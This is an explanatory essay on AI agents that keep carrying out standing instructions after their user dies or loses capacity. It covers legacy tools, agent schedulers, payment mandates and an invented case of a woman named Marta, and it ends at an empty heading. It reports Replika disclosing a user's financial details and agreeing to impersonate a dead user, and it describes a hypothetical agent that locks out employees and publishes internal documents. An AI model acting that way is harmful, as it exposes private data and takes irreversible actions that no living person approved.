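# AI agents carrying out a user's instructions after incapacity or death

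## When an AI agent outlasts the person who instructed it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a person over time, using tools, accounts and memory. Someone can ask one to pay a bill every month, renew a subscription each autumn or publish a manuscript once it is ready. If that person dies, or loses the ability to understand what they asked for, the agent may carry on. Engineers and lawyers can explain a good deal about whether it will carry on and whether the law allows it to. It is harder to say whether carrying out a wish benefits a person who can no longer hold it, and philosophers who study well-being disagree about the answer.

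Software much simpler than an AI agent already keeps acting for people after they die. On 5 March 2014, two workers found the mummified body of Pia Farrenkopf in the back of her car, in the garage of her foreclosed house in Pontiac, Michigan. She had lived alone, and all her bills, including the mortgage and utilities, were paid automatically from her checking account, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Police ID Mummified Body Found At Foreclosed Suburban Home*. The account held $87,199.80 in May 2008, the month she resigned from her job, according to a sheriff's office report cited in the Associated Press's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered*. Nobody deposited money after that, and the mortgage payments stopped when the balance ran out. The bank foreclosed after its warnings went unanswered, CNN (2014) reported, and the workers eventually came to repair a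 hole in the roof.

How long the payments continued after her death is less certain than the headlines suggested. In the first days after the discovery, the authorities told CNN that she had died at least six years earlier. But she received a traffic citation in October 2008, and on 25 February 2009 she made a last withdrawal of $1,500, as the Associated Press later reported, so she was probably alive about five years before the discovery. If *The Mystery of Pia Farrenkopf*, in the newsletter Now I Know, is right that the money ran out in late 2013, the payments continued for at most a little under five years after her death. The amount in the account is also unclear. The undersheriff at first put it at $54,000, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, but he may have meant a later balance.

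Her silence alarmed nobody, because her relatives were used to hearing nothing for years and then getting a postcard from Amsterdam or Las Vegas. She collected her mail at the post office, so none piled up at the house, and a neighbour mowed the grass. The paid bills probably also helped to hide the death, since a house whose mortgage is paid on time looks occupied. The companies taking the money had no way of knowing she was dead, as the personal-finance column Ask Liz Weston's *Q&A* pointed out to a reader who suspected them of taking advantage.

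An automatic payment repeats one transfer until somebody cancels it or the money runs out, but an AI agent can do far more. Zee News' *AI can soon shop, book trips, and handle tasks for you* contrasts chatbots, which mainly reply with text, with agents, which can also operate other software, retrieve data and make decisions along the way. By October 2026 consumer agents were gaining access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). If Farrenkopf had given such an agent control of her email and finances, it might have answered the bank's warnings or found money in another account, delaying the discovery of her death even further.

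*A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, a proposal for software developers, describes a mixture of outcomes after a user's death: some automated tasks continue, others halt unpredictably, and people still receive the user's scheduled messages. The agent has no information that anything has changed unless someone has set up a check, such as a trigger that responds to months of inactivity.

An agent that outlasts its user continues to follow standing instructions, which it is meant to carry out repeatedly or later without a fresh request each time. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design project, Hu and Long (2026) built a website where visitors draft a will for an AI agent to execute after their death. The site only simulates the wills. One participant settled on a single, modest instruction, that the agent should keep their social media photos as they are now, forever, and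 retouch the bad ones. Another, who regretted a past wrong, wanted the agent to go on paying people back and giving, and asked, "Does that still count as me?"

### Four separate questions

A quick verdict for or against letting agents continue in cases like these usually treats four separate questions as one: whether the agent can still act, whether it has the authority to, whether its acting benefits the person, and whether it should act anyway.

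An agent needs working software, valid logins and money to act. Nobody decided to stop Farrenkopf's payments, which continued until the account ran out of money.

An agent can have a working password that it no longer has the authority to use. This distinction between access and authority matters even while the user is alive and well. Mondaq's legal alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes agents that book flights, renew subscriptions and buy gifts within limits their users set in advance, without a human approving individual purchases. The fact that an agent made a payment therefore doesn't show that the user authorised that particular payment.

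An agent's authority to act does not guarantee that the user benefits. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*. Heyneman could see the price and object to it, but a user who has died cannot, and one who has lost capacity may not understand what has gone wrong.

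The remaining question is whether the agent should act anyway, which depends on all the other reasons for and against acting, including other people's needs, promises, the cost, and the value of the work itself. Ask Liz Weston pointed out in discussing Farrenkopf that not every bill should stop the moment someone dies. Hu and Long mention a more famous case. Franz Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod could have done so but refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. People can defend or condemn his refusal without claiming that it helped or harmed Kafka.

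### Desire satisfaction theory

This whole problem depends on the desire satisfaction theory of benefit, which holds that a person benefits when what they desire comes about, whether or not they feel satisfied. Choo (2025) gives the strict form in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, which is that a person benefits non-instrumentally if and only if a desire of theirs is satisfied, and a desire is satisfied if and only if things really are the way the person wants them to be. "Non-instrumentally" excludes whatever is good only for what it leads to. For example, a music lover may want to hear a concert for its own sake, while a taxi to the concert hall is useful to her as a means.

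A desire is therefore satisfied when what the person wanted happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. If a songwriter wants people to listen to her music and love it, and they do, then on this theory that is good for her even if she never finds out. Likewise, someone who wants their friends not to mock them behind their back is harmed if the friends do so, however well they hide it. Choo reports that desire theorists generally consider it a strength of their view that it can account for such cases.

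If only experiences make a life go better or worse, a continuing agent does nothing for a person who never feels any effect of its actions. The desire theory allows benefits that the person never notices, so it cannot rule out a benefit on that ground. But the theory's main attraction gives a reason to doubt that the agent benefits the person. Its supporters want an account on which a person's good cannot be alien to them or leave them indifferent, and a wish the person can no longer hold seems a poor candidate for that. The theory's basic definition does not settle the matter, because it refers to "a desire of theirs" without specifying whether the person must still have the desire when it is fulfilled.

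### Marta's three instructions

An invented example makes the question easier to handle. Marta is a concertgoer, a grandmother and a keeper of bird records. At the start of Year 1, with full capacity, she gives her AI agent three standing instructions:

- (a) renew her concert subscription and book a car to take her to each concert;
- (b) finish indexing the bird records she has kept for thirty years, and publish them;
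- (c) pay £200 a month towards her grandson's training.

At the end of Year 3 she has a stroke. Afterwards she can enjoy quiet music and company, but crowds distress her, and she can no longer have any wishes about the records or the payments. She dies at the end of Year 6. The example has two versions, which differ only in when the bird records appear.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start of Year 1 | Marta gives the three instructions |
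| End of Year 3 | The stroke |
| Start of Year 5 | Version A: the agent publishes the records |
| End of Year 6 | Marta dies |
| Start of Year 8 | Version B: the agent publishes the records |

Marta is incapacitated in Years 4 to 6. Incapacity is the loss of the ability to understand and make a particular decision, so it can be partial, and it can be temporary or permanent. A person who cannot weigh up whether to renew a subscription may still be able to choose which record to play. An incapacitated person can also still have desires. After her stroke, Marta wants the quiet music to continue and wants to get away from crowds. These are real desires, even though she could not defend them in an argument or connect them to a plan.

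With the concert instruction, her earlier wish conflicts with a present aversion. In Year 4 the agent renews the subscription on time and the car arrives at her door. If a carer helps her into it, she ends up in a full concert hall, which is now among the worst places for her. Anyone who holds that fulfilling her old wish still benefits her has to weigh that benefit against her distress and her present desire not to be there. Her original wish may also have been to attend concerts only for as long as she enjoyed them, in which case the agent is following her words after the wish has ended. Once she is dead, the conflict disappears and only the cost of the unused seat and car remains.

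After the stroke, Marta has no view about the bird records, which is different from wanting them kept private. Choo draws the same distinction with a man who used to want to live in Japan and is now neutral about living there, not averse to it. The records are also Marta's own project, with thirty years of her work in them, so nobody can dismiss her wish as being really about somebody else. Had the agent published them in Year 2, while she was still hoping for it, any desire theorist who counts that hope at all would agree that publication was good for her. By Year 5 she is alive but no longer has the hope, and by Year 8 she is dead. If publication benefits her in version A but not in version B, her being alive must make the difference. If it benefits her in neither, the missing desire may be enough to explain why.

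The payments are meant to benefit Marta's grandson. The agent pays out £7,200 before her stroke, another £7,200 between the stroke and her death, and £2,400 a year after that for as long as it has money and nobody stops it. Her grandson clearly gains. Whether Marta does is doubtful, and the doubt doesn't depend on her stroke or death. Some desire theorists hold that only self-regarding desires, those about a person's own life, count towards that person's well-being. On a strict reading of that limit, the payments did not benefit Marta even in Year 1, when she cared about them very much. A looser reading might count them if she wanted to be the grandmother who helped him through his training. With this instruction, it is also easiest to separate the question of whether Marta benefits from the question of what to do, because a young man halfway through a course has a claim on people's concern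 whether or not the money benefits his grandmother.

### Why incapacity and death raise different problems

Marta is still alive after the stroke. The car can frighten her, an evening of quiet music can please her, and her present desires can conflict with her earlier ones. Other people can watch how she reacts and adjust the agent's instructions. Another patient might regain the ability to decide, and could then confirm the old plan or cancel it. The hard part of incapacity is that someone has to decide how much weight a person's earlier wishes get if they conflict with the present ones.

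Once Marta has died, the conflict ends because following her old instructions can no longer distress her or override her later wishes. The law of delegation already distinguishes death from incapacity in one case. A durable power of attorney, a document appointing someone to act on another person's behalf, remains valid if that person becomes incapacitated but ends when they die, as Legal Templates explains.

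Death raises a problem about timing for the theory of well-being. In version A, if publication benefits Marta, there is a living person in Year 5 to whom the benefit could belong. In version B there is no such person, because Marta has died. If the benefit occurs when the records appear, she gains something a year after she has ceased to exist, and Choo regards that sort of result as implausible. If it occurs in Years 1 to 3, when she wanted the records published, then her life was going better in those years because of something an agent would do in Year 8.

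## Digital legacy tools and what sets them off

Several technology companies let users plan what should happen to their accounts when they can no longer manage them. These digital legacy tools were not designed for AI agents, but they address a problem that agents also face, which is how to detect that a user has died or become incapacitated. Each tool relies on a trigger, the event or evidence that activates the user's plan. In most US states, an instruction left in such a tool overrides a will, according to veda.ng, a personal website that reviewed the companies' policies in 2026.

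### Google's Inactive Account Manager

Google's tool acts after an account has been inactive for 3, 6, 12 or 18 months, whichever the user chose, according to Heft-Luthy (2021) in *Google Protects Your Accounts*, a post on the company's security blog. The range was still 3 to 18 months in May 2026, when the University of Manitoba's Digital Death Directory updated its entry on Google.

Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*, an undated help page, lists the signals that count as activity. They include the user's last sign-ins, use of Gmail, recent entries in My Activity (Google's log of what someone does with its services) and check-ins from an Android phone. None of these proves that the owner was using the account. A phone that a relative keeps charged might continue to check in. The list also doesn't distinguish an owner's sign-ins from those of software acting for them, so an AI agent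 that signs in to read its user's email might count as activity. If it did, the user's plan for the inactive account would never start.

A month before the waiting period ends, Google sends a message to the user's phone and an email to an address the user provided. When the period ends, it alerts the user again before giving anyone else access, according to Google's *Set up your Inactive Account Manager*. These warnings suit someone who has just stopped using Gmail and can sign in to stop the process. Marta, after her stroke, might see the message on her phone and not understand what she needed to do.

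The user can name up to ten people for Google to notify and can share different data with each. Google doesn't contact them when the user sets up the plan, only when the account becomes inactive. Each person then gets an email with a subject line and text that the user wrote in advance, plus a footer from Google. The sample footer says the user arranged for the email to go out "after John stopped using his account". The wording is careful because Google knows only that the account is inactive, not whether John is dead.

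If the user chose to share data, the email also lists the available data, such as the contents of Gmail, Drive or YouTube, and includes a download link. Google checks the contact's identity through a mobile phone number the user supplied, so a stranger who intercepts the email can't download the files. Contacts have three months to download them.

Two other options affect people outside this small group. Gmail can automatically reply to anyone who writes, saying that the user no longer uses the account. The user can also ask Google to delete the account, after the three-month download period if there are contacts. This also deletes material the user has made public, including YouTube videos and blogs on Google's Blogger service. If Marta chose deletion and her agent published the bird records on a Blogger site, Google would later take down the records she had asked the agent to publish.

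If a user has not set up a plan, Google reserves the right to delete their account after two years of inactivity. It may also work with immediate family to close a dead user's account, and in certain circumstances it provides some of the contents.

### Apple, Facebook and Microsoft

Apple requires proof of death. A user names one or more Legacy Contacts (up to five, according to the Digital Death Directory) and gives each an access key. The user can send the key to the contact's device, or print it and keep it with a will. After the user dies, the contact sends Apple the key and the death certificate, and Apple reviews the request. Apple also emails the account, so an owner who is still alive has a chance to notice the request.

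If Apple approves the request, the contact gets a new account with access to the dead person's photos, messages, notes, files and device backups. The original account stops working, so an AI agent that depended on that login would lose access. Apple deletes everything three years after it approves the first request. Any contact can delete the data sooner without the others' agreement, as Apple warns users during setup.

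Apple's Legacy Contacts don't get the films, music, books or subscriptions that the user bought, or the passwords, passkeys and payment details stored in iCloud Keychain. Apple can't replace a lost access key, but relatives without one can apply by other routes. Apple was still editing its help page on 2 April 2026, according to veda.ng.

Facebook's legacy contact has a narrower job: looking after a dead user's profile once Facebook has memorialised it, which keeps it online as a place of remembrance. The contact can post a message, handle friend requests, update photos and, if the user allowed it, download shared content, according to *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025). But they can't log in as the dead person, read private messages, edit old posts or remove friends. Users can instead choose to have their account deleted after they die. In 2026, veda.ng described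 much the same arrangement.

Microsoft used to accept a death certificate from the next of kin, but it ended that process without a public announcement, according to *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026). The company now considers releasing the contents of a personal account only after being served with a valid subpoena or court order, and it warns that an order doesn't guarantee release. The rule covers "deceased or incapacitated" users. In Germany and China, relatives of a dead user can instead apply to customer support with a death certificate and proof of inheritance or of a close family relationship.

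A relative who knows the password can close the user's Microsoft account. Otherwise, Microsoft freezes an unused Outlook.com or OneDrive account after one year, deletes the emails and files shortly afterwards, and lets the whole Microsoft account expire after two years. This policy replaced an earlier death-certificate process, but the change was easy to miss. Microsoft's help page has no date, and veda.ng's review still described the old process.

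OneDrive users can spare their families from having to go to court by inviting a trusted contact and sharing a code that never expires, according to Microsoft's undated *Gaining access to someone's OneDrive after their death*. The contact enters the code, waits 72 hours and can then view and download the files, but not change the originals. Microsoft doesn't ask for a death certificate, and it offers the tool for owners who "can't use" their accounts as well as for those who have died.

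| Tool or rule | Trigger | Who acts | What is done | Covers incapacity? | Most recent description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Inactive Account Manager | 3, 6, 12 or 18 months of inactivity | Google, then up to ten contacts | Contacts can download chosen data for three months; optional automatic reply and deletion | Yes, if the account falls silent | May 2026 |
| Apple Legacy Contact | Access key and death certificate | A contact applies and Apple reviews | Contact can access most data for three years, then Apple deletes it | No | April 2026 |
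| Facebook legacy contact | Memorialisation after death | Facebook, then the contact | Contact looks after the profile, or Facebook deletes it if the user chose that | No | 2026 |
| Microsoft accounts in general | Subpoena or court order | Whoever obtains the order, then Microsoft | Microsoft considers releasing data | Yes | May 2026 |
| OneDrive Digital legacy | Code and a 72-hour wait | The trusted contact | Contact can view and download files | Yes | 2026 |

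### Silence or a certificate

An inactivity trigger covers incapacity because it depends only on whether the user has stopped using the account, whatever the cause. It can therefore fire by mistake when someone moves to another email provider, or spends months in hospital and then recovers. A shorter waiting period makes such mistakes more likely, and a contact who has already downloaded the files can keep them even if the user returns.

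Death certificates are rarely wrong, because officials issue them only after someone has established the death. But a tool that requires one will not activate if a stroke leaves the user incapacitated for three years.

Suppose Marta stops using all her accounts when she has her stroke at the end of Year 3, and nothing else registers as activity. With a three-month waiting period, Google would email her contacts around the end of March in Year 4. With an 18-month period, it would email them in the middle of Year 5, about six months after the agent publishes the bird records in version A. Her Apple contact, however well prepared, could do nothing until she died at the end of Year 6.

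Having no plan could be worse. Google could delete her account at the end of Year 5, while she was still alive. If she kept her thirty years of bird records on OneDrive, Microsoft would freeze them at the end of Year 4 and delete them soon afterwards, at about the time the agent was due to publish them. Her agent might prevent this by opening the files, if Microsoft counted that as use of the account. The same kind of activity could also stop Google's tool from noticing her absence.

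OneDrive's code avoids both the long wait and the need for a certificate, but anyone with a valid code and an accepted invitation can request access while the owner is still well. Microsoft copies the owner in on its emails to the contact, which helps only if the owner can read them. Otherwise the owner's main protection is having chosen an honest contact. That may be a reasonable risk for family photographs, but it would be a greater one for an agent with access to a bank account, because 72 hours is very little time for anybody to notice a mistake.

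### What the tools leave to people

None of these tools would carry out any of Marta's three instructions. They mostly release data, restrict access to it or delete it. Google's prewritten emails and automatic replies come closest to acting for the user, and all they do is deliver a message. (Bennett and Bennett describe a patent that Meta obtained in December 2025 for a system that could go much further and post in a dead user's name.)

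A contact who downloaded Marta's bird records could complete her half-finished index and publish it, give it to a local bird society or leave it on a hard drive. Google's tool doesn't oblige them to do what Marta wanted. However, they could visit Marta, see how she was and ask her old birdwatching friends what the project had meant to her. An agent following her standing instruction would publish the records without checking any of this, unless someone had told it to.

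The tools barely cover the other two instructions. Apple withholds passwords and payment details, so a Legacy Contact couldn't use them to cancel the concert subscription or continue the payments to her grandson. Microsoft advises stopping its own subscriptions by closing the customer's bank account or card, revoking the payment authorisation or informing the bank.

When decisions are left to people, they may disagree. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (Khadka, Goswami and Das, 2026) describes cases in which a dead person's child wanted to close an account while the partner wanted to preserve its messages. Apple lets any single contact delete everything, so whoever acted first would prevail in such a dispute.

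### Who uses them, and what goes wrong

The available studies suggest relatively few people set up these tools, though the samples are small. Wermie and Latulipe (2026), in *Exploring Older Adults’ Perceptions of Digital Legacy*, interviewed 15 people aged 55 or over across Canada. Only four had set up a legacy contact on any platform, and four kept a list of passwords. Fifteen volunteers are too few to establish a national rate, and people who agree to be interviewed about their digital legacy have probably given it more thought than most.

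Even those who had named a contact or written down their passwords had seldom decided what should happen to their data. Many participants wanted it deleted but hadn't told anyone. Far more people seem to want a plan than have one. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 1,020 Australians, most of whom wanted some control over what happens to their data after they die.

People also want different things for different kinds of data. Thirteen of the 15 Canadians would have their shopping accounts deleted, while nine would pass on or archive their medical records. Nine wanted their email deleted only after a delay, because their heirs might need it to settle remaining affairs. Google's tool can accommodate some of this by letting users choose which data each contact receives. According to the Digital Death Directory, Apple's tool doesn't let users set different outcomes for different types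 of data. Wermie and Latulipe hope to design a "digital directive" that would record such choices in one document, modelled on the medical directives people write about end-of-life care.

Some older people have purposes in mind beyond their families. In *That's something that as a senior person you have to consider now*, Thangaraj, Brubaker, Malkin and colleagues (2025) interview 16 older adults and discuss donating data after death for the greater good. Marta's bird records would suit such a donation, but a tool that can only send files to named contacts or delete them has no setting for it.

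Many companies offer no digital legacy tools for users to set up. Fewer than 15% of popular online platforms have clear systems for handling a user's death, according to University of Colorado Boulder researchers in *Do you know how to prepare for your digital life after death?* (New Pittsburgh Courier, 2025).

Relatives often get stuck before they reach any of these procedures. Khadka and colleagues analysed 800 Reddit posts, written between 2009 and 2026, about dead people's accounts and devices. A phone or other device was the main concern in 30% of the posts, more than any other kind of asset. Phones matter because they hold saved passwords and receive the codes that open other accounts. A relative might need the phone to get into the email, and the email to reset the password for another account. The National Law Review points out that Google's tool does not unlock the phone.

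Losing data was the main risk in 49% of the Reddit posts, and losing money in 16%. Children were the largest group trying to act, while executors or other legal representatives appeared in only a small share of cases, so the person trying to act often has no formal role. These percentages are more useful for learning what goes wrong than how often, because people whose arrangements worked have little reason to post. They also depend on one researcher's coding of all the posts.

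In August 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were recruiting people over 60 in the United States for interviews of about 90 minutes on what they do to make sure that others can reach their accounts if they die or become incapacitated (*CMU Study Participants Needed*, 2025). The study therefore covers incapacity, which Apple's and Facebook's tools leave out. Tang and Wu, also from Carnegie Mellon, warn in *How to prepare your online life for your death* that giving heirs a list of passwords is only the first step. The locked phones in the Reddit posts suggest one reason, since a correct password may be useless if the service also sends a code to a phone that nobody can open.

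### When the account belongs to an AI assistant

A user's account with an AI assistant may hold the instructions themselves, along with whatever the user has said about them over the years. Since OpenAI changed the system on 4 June 2026, ChatGPT's main memory has been a summary that the model writes from the user's chats, files and connected apps, according to a review on veda.ng. A living user can edit, delete or turn off this memory. The review found no procedure at OpenAI for a user's death, no way to name an heir and no form for submitting a death certificate. It also reports that Ars Technica searched OpenAI's public pages in December 2025 and found no policy on dead users.

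The evidence on Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is more indirect. According to veda.ng, estate-planning guides that checked Anthropic's public documents in June 2026 found no process for bereaved relatives and no way to transfer an account. Google is a partial exception because its assistant, Gemini, is part of the Google account that Inactive Account Manager covers. But the help pages don't list Gemini's memory among the data that users can share, so a contact might receive a user's email without it. Veda.ng's account of Microsoft was out of date, so its reports of missing procedures also need some caution. A company may have an unpublished process or may have added one since.

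At least one request for a dead user's data has led to a lawsuit. The estate of a woman killed by her son, who then killed himself, asked OpenAI for his full ChatGPT history. According to veda.ng, OpenAI refused to let the estate use more than the fragments already disclosed, citing a confidentiality term the son had accepted. The estate argues that the chats became its property. Google and Apple can ask users in advance who should see which data, but OpenAI had no such choice by the son on record.

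To test how chatbots handle a user's death, Van Kempen and colleagues opened six accounts on ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, and filled them with invented personal details, including a mock credit card number. A day later they asked the chatbots what would happen if the user died, and also posed as a dead user's friend. ChatGPT did not disclose the personal details and referred them to OpenAI to delete or transfer the account. However, it also indicated that someone with access to the account could have the chat history or memory deleted without proving that the user was dead. Replika disclosed personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead user.

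The test covered only six accounts, and a chatbot can describe company policy incorrectly. It does show that when there is no official procedure, access depends largely on who has the login. A relative with Marta's password could read, change or erase her agent's memory, while a relative without it might get nothing. If Marta had told the agent in Year 2 that the payments should end once her grandson qualified, that remark might survive only in a memory file that her family had no standard way to request after her death.

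## How an AI agent can go on working after its user falls silent

A language model does nothing until a program sends it input. If Marta's AI agent were only a chat window, it would have stopped working when she stopped typing. It continues because other software sends the model instructions, which the agent carries out using whatever logins and money she left in place.

### What keeps an agent running

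OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers, has a scheduled wake-up called a heartbeat. By default it runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Each time, the model can work through a checklist that the user keeps in a file. Heartbeat messages go to nobody unless the user changes a setting, so an agent could run every half hour for months without anyone hearing from it.

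OpenClaw has a scheduler for jobs that must run at a particular time. It runs in the background program, outside the model, and saves its jobs to disk so that a restart doesn't erase them, as OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains. On the day Marta's concert subscription is due, the scheduler starts the model and supplies the instruction, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the date.

Some tasks don't start with an instruction. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes an optional feature that infers follow-ups from ordinary conversation and raises them at a later heartbeat. If Marta mentioned a hospital appointment, the agent might later ask her how it went. It keeps these inferred follow-ups only for a short time, but a recurring job can stay on disk until somebody deletes it.

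Hermes, an agent framework from Nous Research, also has a heartbeat and a scheduler. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats*, the heartbeat adds a prompt to the conversation in the same form as a message from the user. The model could therefore keep receiving "user" messages after the user died.

The agent also needs a working login for the concert hall's website and a saved card to renew Marta's subscription, and another login to book the car. If all of these still work in Year 4, neither task requires Marta to say anything.

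### What stops it

Most things that stop an agent are unrelated to what its user wanted. A login expires, and the website requires a code sent to Marta's phone. Her card expires. The subscription to the AI model lapses, perhaps because it was charged to the same card. If the agent runs on her laptop, a relative clearing the house can stop all its work by unplugging the machine, and might restart it by plugging the machine back in and starting the program.

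An agent can also stop because nobody answers a question it has asked. If its designers require Marta's approval for any payment over £100 and she can no longer give it, the agent won't make those payments. It may continue to make smaller ones.

These failures could happen in any order. If Marta's card expires in Year 4 but her bank transfers continue, the agent can no longer renew a subscription that now distresses her, and it keeps sending money to her grandson. If the bank login fails first, her grandson stops receiving money while the car keeps arriving to take her to concerts.

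### Purchases while the user is absent

A user can limit an agent's spending more deliberately with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Google handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2, released with the handover, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. It is still a pre-release version, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

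AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example that would suit Marta, in which a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent first repeats back its understanding of the request. The user then approves a set of limits on a trusted screen, for instance with a fingerprint, and the approval becomes a digitally signed "mandate". The mandate is "open" at this stage because it sets the limits but not the exact purchase.

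The user no longer needs to be present. When tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs it. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket with its own key. The company holding the payment details checks the payment against the user's limits, and the seller checks the basket against them. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out this sequence, and none of the steps checks whether the user is still alive or able to make decisions. In Year 8, Marta's signature will still prove only that she approved the limits in Year 1.

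What an agent can go on doing therefore depends largely on the limits the user has set. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of approved sellers, a window of dates and a frequency from daily to annual. Its example of a repeating mandate permits one payment a month, at most 12 times. But both the maximum number of payments and the expiry date are optional. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate lasts one hour.

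Suppose Marta signs a mandate at the start of Year 1 that lets the agent renew her concert subscription once a year, at most three times. The agent renews it in Years 1, 2 and 3. The mandate doesn't cover a renewal in Year 4, by which time a concert would distress her. Without a maximum or an expiry date, it would still cover a renewal in Year 8, after her death, provided the card worked and the price stayed within her limits.

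An end date could also hurt her grandson. AP2 is designed for paying merchants, so suppose Marta pays his college directly. A 12-month mandate signed at the start of Year 3 would expire just as she had her stroke, and the payments would stop. An end date stops every payment the mandate covers, including those she would have wanted to continue as well as the concerts.

Sellers and payment companies can also refuse to proceed until the user comes back and approves the exact purchase. This check works if Marta has died. It is less reliable after a stroke, because a carer could help her put her finger on the sensor, and a fingerprint doesn't show whether she understands what she is approving.

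### How much an agent can infer from silence

An agent could instead watch for signs that something has happened to its user, and the simplest sign is silence. Suppose it raises an alarm after 30 days without a word. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Each year, 1% of users die or lose capacity, and all of them fall silent. Another 4% fall silent for 30 days for harmless reasons, such as a long holiday. Out of 10,000 users, that makes 100 true alarms and 400 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is

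0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

so only one alarm in five is true.

Now suppose the agent asks a contact whom the user named in advance. If the user really has died or lost capacity, the contact confirms it 90% of the time. If the user is fine, the contact wrongly confirms the alarm 5% of the time, perhaps because they haven't heard from the user either and assume the worst. That leaves 90 true alarms and 20 false ones, and the probability rises to

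(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

or about four in five.

But contacts don't always reply. If a fifth of them never answer and the agent treats their silence as a yes, much of the improvement disappears.

| What the agent treats as proof | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of silence | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Silence, and the contact confirms (all contacts reply) | 90 | 20 | 82% |
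| Silence, and the contact confirms (a fifth never reply) | 72 | 16 | 82% |
| Silence, and the contact confirms or never replies | 92 | 96 | 49% |

An agent that requires confirmation keeps the 82%, but it misses 28 of the 100 real cases. Whether requiring confirmation is worthwhile depends on what the agent does next. Pausing a concert subscription by mistake does little harm, but sending farewell letters to the family of someone who is on a long walking holiday is much worse and can't be undone.

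The answer also depends on who the users are. Among very old people, 12% might die or lose capacity each year. If harmless silences stayed at 4%, three out of four alarms would be correct before the agent checked with anyone.

Silence may be weaker evidence of a user's incapacity or death for an agent than for an email account, because people give an agent standing instructions so that they don't have to keep talking to it. A contented user might say nothing for months. Incapacity also doesn't always produce silence. After her stroke, Marta might go on tapping at her phone, and the agent might count each tap as a sign that she was well.

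An agent that reads its user's email has other evidence, such as a discharge letter from a hospital. Services could also help by separating the agent's activity from the user's. A FIDO Alliance working group will try to define that boundary, according to Help Net Security. If Google could tell Marta's sign-ins from her agent's, the agent's activity would no longer have to delay her plan for the account.

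A contact who replies promptly may still have reasons to mislead the agent. Marta's grandson would be an obvious person to ask, but he gets £200 a month for as long as the agent believes she is well. A neighbour with nothing to gain would be a safer choice, and could also tell the agent whether Marta had died or was in hospital.

### Proposals for agents whose users have died

*WAKE*, the post-mortem protocol mentioned earlier, would have an agent try to reach its user directly, then through other channels, and then through emergency contacts. A person chosen in advance would have to confirm the death before anything else happened. The agent would then become a caretaker, delivering final messages, keeping critical tasks going for a grace period and pausing anything discretionary. Finally, it would archive its memory, reduce it to a structured summary or delete it, as the user had chosen.

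The outline doesn't cover three years of Marta's case. Her chosen person couldn't confirm a death in Year 4, and the protocol has no separate procedure for a user who is alive but incapacitated, so the agent would presumably carry on as before, including with the concerts. After her death, her payments might count as critical, but the bird records probably wouldn't unless she had listed them.

*Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, from the advocacy site We Need API Liability, proposes a stricter rule. In its invented example, a company founder named Alice has an agent that acts if she gives no sign of life for seven days. She dies, and a week later the agent locks employees out of the company's systems, moves its funds into escrow and publishes internal documents. Under the proposed rule, a living person would have to take responsibility for each such action; otherwise, the agent would enter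 a safe state. The rule would also protect Alice if she had only spent a week in hospital, and it would stop Marta's agent from publishing her records unless somebody agreed to answer for it.

Both are small independent proposals, and neither describes a system in use. The documentation, proposals and studies discussed here include no case of an AI agent acting for long after its user's death. The closest real example is Pia Farrenkopf's payments, which involved no AI. A real case might be hard to spot, because an agent that keeps paying bills and answering email removes the usual signs that something is wrong.

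### Marta's bird records

Google's Inactive Account Manager would send Marta's bird records to the people she chose or delete them. Her agent has a harder job, because the instruction "Finish indexing the records and publish them" leaves open most of the decisions, which Marta can no longer make.

Suppose that in Year 4 the agent reaches 40 entries giving the exact nest sites of a rare bird of prey. Egg thieves could use these entries if they were published online. In Year 2 the agent could have asked Marta and had an answer within a minute. Now it could publish the entries unchanged, leave them out, replace each location with the nearest town, or postpone publication altogether. Her instruction permits at least the first three.

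The agent can look for evidence of what Marta would have said. If she always removed nest sites before sending records to her local bird society, the agent can reasonably infer that she would want to give only the nearest town. If she used to complain that secretive birdwatchers made their records useless to science, she probably would have wanted to share the exact sites. If the agent finds no evidence either way, it has to guess, and its guess will depend more on the model's training than on what it knows about Marta.

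It may also miss evidence that exists. According to Nous Research, each scheduled job in Hermes starts in a fresh session without the earlier conversation. If Marta mentioned nest sites while chatting in Year 2 and nobody saved the remark in the job or in the agent's memory, the job would run without that information.

Other problems are about facts. The entry "m. warbler" in a 20-year-old notebook could mean a marsh warbler or a moustached warbler, and perhaps only Marta knew which she had seen. A careful agent would mark the entry as uncertain rather than pick the likelier bird and risk publishing a sighting that never happened under Marta's name, when she can't correct it.

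These choices affect whether the agent published what Marta wanted, which has to be settled before asking whether publication benefits her in Year 5. An index with vaguer locations for 40 nests is probably still what she wanted, but one with hundreds of invented sightings probably isn't, even if it looks finished. The question is harder in Version B, because the agent works for three more years without her and has more chances to depart from what she intended.

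### Agents that imitate their users

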